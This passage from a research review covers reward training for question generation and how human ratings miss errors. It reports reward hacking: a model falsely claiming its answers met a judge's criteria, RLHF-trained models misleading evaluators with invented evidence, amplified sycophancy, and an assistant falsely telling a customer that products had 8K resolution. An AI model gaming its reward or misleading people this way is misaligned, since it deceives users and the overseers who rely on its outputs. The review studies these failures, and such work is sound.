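The correlation between a reward and human ratings describes only the questions that people have rated so far, and fine-tuning changes which questions the model writes. If a reward scores "what year" questions too highly, the error barely affects the correlation when they are one question in nine, but it matters a great deal once they make up almost half the output. Checking the correlation is an easy way to reject bad rewards, but to approve one, researchers would also have to repeat the check on fresh outputs during training.

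### Was the reward or the algorithm at fault?

A bad result from reward training could also come from the training algorithm. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned a German–English translation system with REINFORCE. The system's score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with a reward based on BLEU, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1 for every output.

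A constant reward carries no information, but each update still raises the probability of the output the model has just generated, which was usually already likely. This makes the distribution more peaked, which can itself improve BLEU. In simulations with a vocabulary of about 30,000, Choshen and colleagues found that the best word became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started as the second most probable. REINFORCE may therefore be too slow to find good outputs that the starting model rarely produces.

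Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that the reward can matter more than this. When they adapted a translation system to a new type of text, a constant reward left BLEU at 20.35, while an informative reward, with the average reward subtracted, raised it to 24.53. On the type of text the system had already been trained on, gains were small with any reward.

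The reward is the more likely cause of the 2019 question generators' worse questions. Fine-tuning raised the rewards, and perplexity rose when the models were trained on the QA reward but fell when they were trained on the LM reward. A general sharpening of the distribution would not depend on the reward in this way. Hosking and Riedel also subtracted the average reward, so a constant reward would have given every question a weight of zero. The 2020 experiment also supports this explanation, since the same training method improved the ratings with one reward and lowered them with another.

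The algorithm may still have contributed, since REINFORCE with beam search rarely tries questions to which the starting model assigns low probability, even good ones. A stronger algorithm would explore more widely, but it would also be better at finding flaws in the reward.

### Reranking instead of training

Hosking and Riedel proposed having the starting model write many questions for each passage and answer, then using their rewards only to pick the best one or discard the worst. Choshen and colleagues likewise suggest that reranking may achieve some of the gains of reward training more easily.

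The rewards are better suited to filtering questions than to training a model, where they could do harm. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, a question picked at random is good 20% of the time, and one picked from the high scorers is good 43% of the time.

Reranking limits exploitation of the reward because the generator never changes. If the generator writes a particular question with probability $\pi(y)$, the chance that this question appears among $n$ independent attempts is at most $n\,\pi(y)$, and it can't be selected unless it appears. Suppose one question in 1,000 from the starting model is a keyword string like "who in anglicans ?" With 10 attempts, such a string appears only about 1% of the time. Fine-tuning has no such limit, because each update can make the string more likely to be generated and reinforced again.

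With 1,000 attempts, though, at least one such string will appear 63% of the time, and it may well score higher than every proper question. Reranking also doesn't remove high-scoring faults that are already common in the starting model's output. *ExpertGenQA* (2025) reports a weakness of this kind in a much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters. Rephrasing generated questions to sound more human, without changing their content, sharply raised their scores. The rephrased questions even outscored questions written by experts. A system that reranked questions with this score would select partly for tone.

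### Reward training with large language models

The experiments from 2018 to 2021 used small recurrent networks that often wrote ungrammatical questions. Large language models already write fluently, so researchers now reward other qualities.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask users for information missing from their requests. A second language model played the user and had the missing information. A question earned a reward of 1 if answering it required any of that information, and 0 otherwise. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of cases and o3-mini's in 20%.

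The published examples leave some room for doubt. For a task about helping a teacher plan maths lessons, the trained model generated the question "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which is close to what the teacher wanted to know. A simulated user that has the hidden procedure can answer this, but a real teacher might not be able to. The annotators may have missed this problem because they were told to prefer questions that inspire further thought.

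*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) based its reward on human judgement. Experts rated 572 pairs of questions and research papers on whether the question demanded real thought, cited evidence from the paper, and engaged with its content. The researchers trained a reward model that predicted these ratings with 72% accuracy, then used it to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write peer-review questions. In a blind evaluation by experts, human reviewers' questions scored 1.57 out of 3, o3's 0.80, the trained model's 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.60.

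The experts did not rate the model from before reward training, so the evidence that training improved it is a rise from 0.28 to 0.55 in the reward model's scores. That kind of evidence proved misleading in 2019. However, the reward model scored o3, Gemini and the trained model 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11 points lower than the experts did. This is reassuring, because if the trained model had learned to exploit the reward, its reward score should have been too high relative to the other two.

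Neither study repeats the 2019 paper's central comparison, in which people rated the same generator before and after reward training. *Exploiting Intrinsic Duality for Multi-Hop Question Generation* (2026) comes closer by comparing a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model with and without an added question-answering process. In 300 pairwise comparisons, people clearly preferred the version with question answering on relevance. This supports the idea that question answering can provide information about question quality, but it doesn't show that a model should train on it as a reward.

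*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) shows what the missing test could look like, though for computer code. It compares models trained with and without an automatic reward for code quality. To check whether the models had exploited the reward, the researchers showed people pairs of solutions. People preferred the solution from the model trained with the reward in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. So training on an automatic score can produce work that people prefer, at least for code.

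Models also still exploit their rewards. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model scored answers against a list of criteria, and another model trained on those scores. As training went on, the second model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give such answers high scores. The scores fell when the researchers had a judge regrade the suspect answers with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote supporting text.

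## How does the paper relate to Hosking's later work on human feedback?

The 2019 paper used human ratings as the standard for judging automatic rewards, and the rewards did not meet it. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, tested that standard by examining what people's ratings of language model outputs capture and what they miss. By 2024, human ratings had become the usual way to evaluate large language models and, increasingly, a source of rewards for training them.

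### What an overall score leaves out

The first experiment used 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were references from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error each text contained: harmful content, bad grammar, acting beyond a chatbot's limits, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. The groups were separate because checking for errors first changes the overall score people give.

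The researchers then used Lasso regression to estimate how many points each error cost. In its usual form, this method minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \Big(s_i - b + \sum_k w_k e_{ik}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $s_i$ is the overall score of text $i$, $b$ is the predicted score of a text without errors, $e_{ik}$ is 1 if the text contains error $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the cost of that error. The last term, with $\alpha = 0.01$ here, pushes small costs to exactly zero.

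Six of the ten errors lowered human ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered them much less.

The penalty term doesn't explain this difference. If errors occur independently, it shrinks an error's estimated effect by $\alpha / (p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of texts with that error. Refusals occurred in about 2% of texts and factual errors in about 6%, so the penalty reduced the estimated effect of a refusal by roughly 0.5 points and that of a factual error by 0.2. Without the penalty, the difference would probably be larger. The four errors with an estimated effect of zero each occurred in less than 1% of texts, where the penalty removes a full point or more, so the result doesn't show that people don't mind harmful or ungrammatical text.

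Factual errors had little effect on people's ratings, perhaps because people don't care much about them or because they don't notice them. The second experiment supports the latter explanation.

### Errors in a confident tone

For this experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 new outputs and varied the tone with hidden instructions. Some told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", others to be cautious and uncertain, and others to use complex or simple language. A change of tone could also change how many errors a text really contains, so the researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found errors in these shares of the outputs:

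| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, although the researchers found the most there. Even if every factual error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most 57% of the factual errors in the cautious outputs and 9% in the assertive ones.

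The researchers' percentages are consistent with finding factual errors in 6 of 48 cautious outputs, 12 of 59 with no instruction and 14 of 57 assertive ones. These samples are too small to establish that assertive outputs contained more factual errors. Crowdworkers undercounted errors by 17 percentage points more in assertive outputs than in cautious ones, only slightly above a rough 95% margin of 15 points. The evidence that crowdworkers missed most factual errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that an assertive tone made them miss more. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis and could see the tone of each text as they checked it.

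Across the outputs, rated assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, so it accounts for about 46% of the variation in the scores. This doesn't establish that people reward confidence, since good answers may sound more assertive. If the correlation includes refusals, it may also partly reflect a dislike of getting no answer. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered scores the most in the first experiment.

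### Why the comparison of Llama 2 with Command is only preliminary

If people prefer assertive text, training on their preferences could make models more assertive. The standard method for such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. Hosking and colleagues compared two models to look for this effect. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere trained without RLHF.

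They rightly call this preliminary evidence. The models come from different companies and differ in size and training data, any of which could affect tone. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on human preference scores, but unlike in RLHF, the model didn't generate new outputs for scoring during training. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human preferences, and it includes no model trained without them. Llama 2 also wasn't always assertive. When it was asked how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, its response included a warning that the drink might be illegal or toxic, but no recipe. Finally, the comparison favours Command, and both of Hosking's co-authors worked at Cohere.

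A proper test would compare the same model before and after RLHF, as Hosking and Riedel did with their question generator.

### What this implies for the 2019 ratings

The 2024 paper calls human preference scores a proxy for usefulness, which nobody can observe directly. This doesn't contradict the 2019 paper, because researchers can use an imperfect measure to identify a much worse one.

The text that people rated had also changed. In 2019, raters scored human-written questions far above generated ones. In the 2024 paper's first experiment, the human-written references scored 3.62, within the four models' range of 3.49 to 3.79. Raters in 2019 mostly had to notice garbled questions, but when text is fluent, the important differences are often in facts that take effort to check.

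Neither paper tests how far the later findings apply to the earlier ratings, so the rest of this answer is inference. The most relevant result comes from an attention check in which Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly rated it lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgements.

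The 2019 raters may likewise have marked a question down for relevance because its grammar was bad, or for fluency because it was irrelevant. The separate drops in fluency and relevance would then be partly the same drop counted twice. But the raters must have separated the two to some extent, because the fine-tuned model with the higher fluency rating of the two had the lower relevance rating.

A bias towards assertive text is less of a concern. A question of about ten words makes few claims and has little room for an authoritative tone, and the raters judged it against a passage and a marked answer. To explain the 2019 result, the bias would also have to favour the starting model's questions, which have no obvious reason to sound more confident. The finding that fine-tuning failed to improve the questions therefore still holds despite the later criticism of human ratings.

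### Is there a continuous theme?

The record only partly supports seeing the two papers as steps in one research programme. On that reading, Hosking first showed that automatic rewards are poor proxies for human judgement, then that human judgement is a poor proxy for usefulness.

Hosking's thesis does contain a similar argument. In the section on evaluation, Hosking notes that the overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE correlate poorly with human judgements, and describes a failure in a newer measure called prevalence, which estimates how many customer reviews support each sentence of a summary. Using "The rooms are clean and comfortable" as the summary for every hotel in a dataset earned a prevalence score of 72%, while human-written summaries scored 44%. Like "who in anglicans ?", this sentence scores well without being useful, although no training was needed to find it. Hosking proposes a corrected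 version of the measure.

The same section cites the 2024 paper as a warning about human evaluation but still treats human evaluation as the best way to measure a model's performance. In Hosking's own experiments, people compared two outputs on one quality at a time, such as fluency or preservation of meaning. This reduces reliance on a single overall score, but raters can still confuse one quality with another.

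On the other side, the 2024 paper doesn't cite the 2019 one. The thesis cites the 2019 paper in its introduction, but as an example of question generation and not as evidence about rewards. Evaluation appears in the conclusion as an "additional" theme, since the main subject is how models should represent text internally. The publication list in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language processing papers, gives the same impression. Of the seven papers on the page for *Tom Hosking*, five from 2021 to 2024 propose methods for paraphrasing, summarising reviews or interpreting questions across languages, and only the 2019 paper is mainly about evaluation. (The archive doesn't cover ICLR, so the 2024 paper is missing.)

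Evaluation is better described as a problem Hosking kept running into than as a planned line of research. The two papers fit together logically, but there is little sign that the earlier one led to the later one.

### Does training on human preferences amplify the bias?

In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, an article for a company that recruits study participants, Hosking (2024) leaves open whether biases grow when a reward model learns from human ratings, and whether they grow further when a language model trains on that reward. Later studies have examined both steps, mostly for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

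The bias in the human data may be small. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The preferred response was more often the one that agreed more, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But for false or unjustified claims about moral and personal matters, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of responses. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The strength of the bias depends on who gives the ratings and how researchers collect them.

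Reward models can also add biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that superficial features of responses, such as padding, have an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but −0.12 with those of people. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models are still biased, for instance towards the phrasing of familiar models.

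Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how optimisation can enlarge a small bias. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For weak optimisation, the change in how often a trait $g$ appears is approximately

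$$\beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(g, r),$$

with the covariance taken over the original model's responses. The trait becomes more common if responses that have it earn higher rewards on average.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing response earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$. With the same reward difference, agreement rises to 29% when $\beta = 1$ and 65% when $\beta = 4$. The same calculation would apply to assertiveness.

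Shapira and colleagues then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. The models scored agreement higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring response from more attempts increased sycophancy, while on the others it made sycophancy less common. Optimisation can therefore reduce a flaw or make it worse, depending on the reward.

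By late 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues had made the matched comparison that Hosking and colleagues lacked. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF. The model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each was right. When the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, RLHF raised approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after training, up from 46.7%. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

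In Hosking and Riedel's 2019 paper, human ratings fell as the reward rose, so people could detect the problem. In Wen and colleagues' study, the reward and human approval both rose without a matching gain in accuracy, and people could detect the failure only by checking against an answer key. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the failure.

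They didn't measure assertiveness. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, come closer by comparing five models before and after post-training, which includes training on example answers as well as on preferences. They asked 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers in which the model's average word probability was at least 95%. That count was 10 to 35 times higher after post-training, and for one model it went from 97 to 1,366. Part of the rise came from the chat format, but with identical prompts the count was still 4 to 14 times higher in three model families. The study measures numerical confidence, which can differ from tone, since a model can be 99% certain that its next word should be "perhaps". The result makes Hosking's suspicion more plausible but doesn't test it directly.

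### Measuring usefulness more directly

Hosking and colleagues suggest training and paying annotators properly, and combining several people's judgements carefully. In the article, Hosking doubts that this is enough, because there are probably other biases and finding them all seems impossible. The alternative is to measure whether outputs are useful in practice rather than whether they please people at first sight.

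Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this idea with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, and the customer wanted something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution. They trained one model on feedback given right after the conversation, and another on feedback given after the evaluator had learned something about how the purchase turned out. A language model played both customer and evaluator during training.

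Two hundred people then tried the assistants. The researchers scored each decision as −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option.

| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Usefulness (−1 to 1) | Buyers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
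| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so an ordinary human evaluation would have shown no important difference between the assistants. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution.

This is good evidence for Hosking's second remedy in a setting where success is easy to define. A shopper's requirement is either met or not, and the outcome is known soon after the purchase. For a summary, a lesson or medical advice, the outcome may take months to appear and may have many other causes, so researchers would have to choose another proxy for usefulness and check it too.
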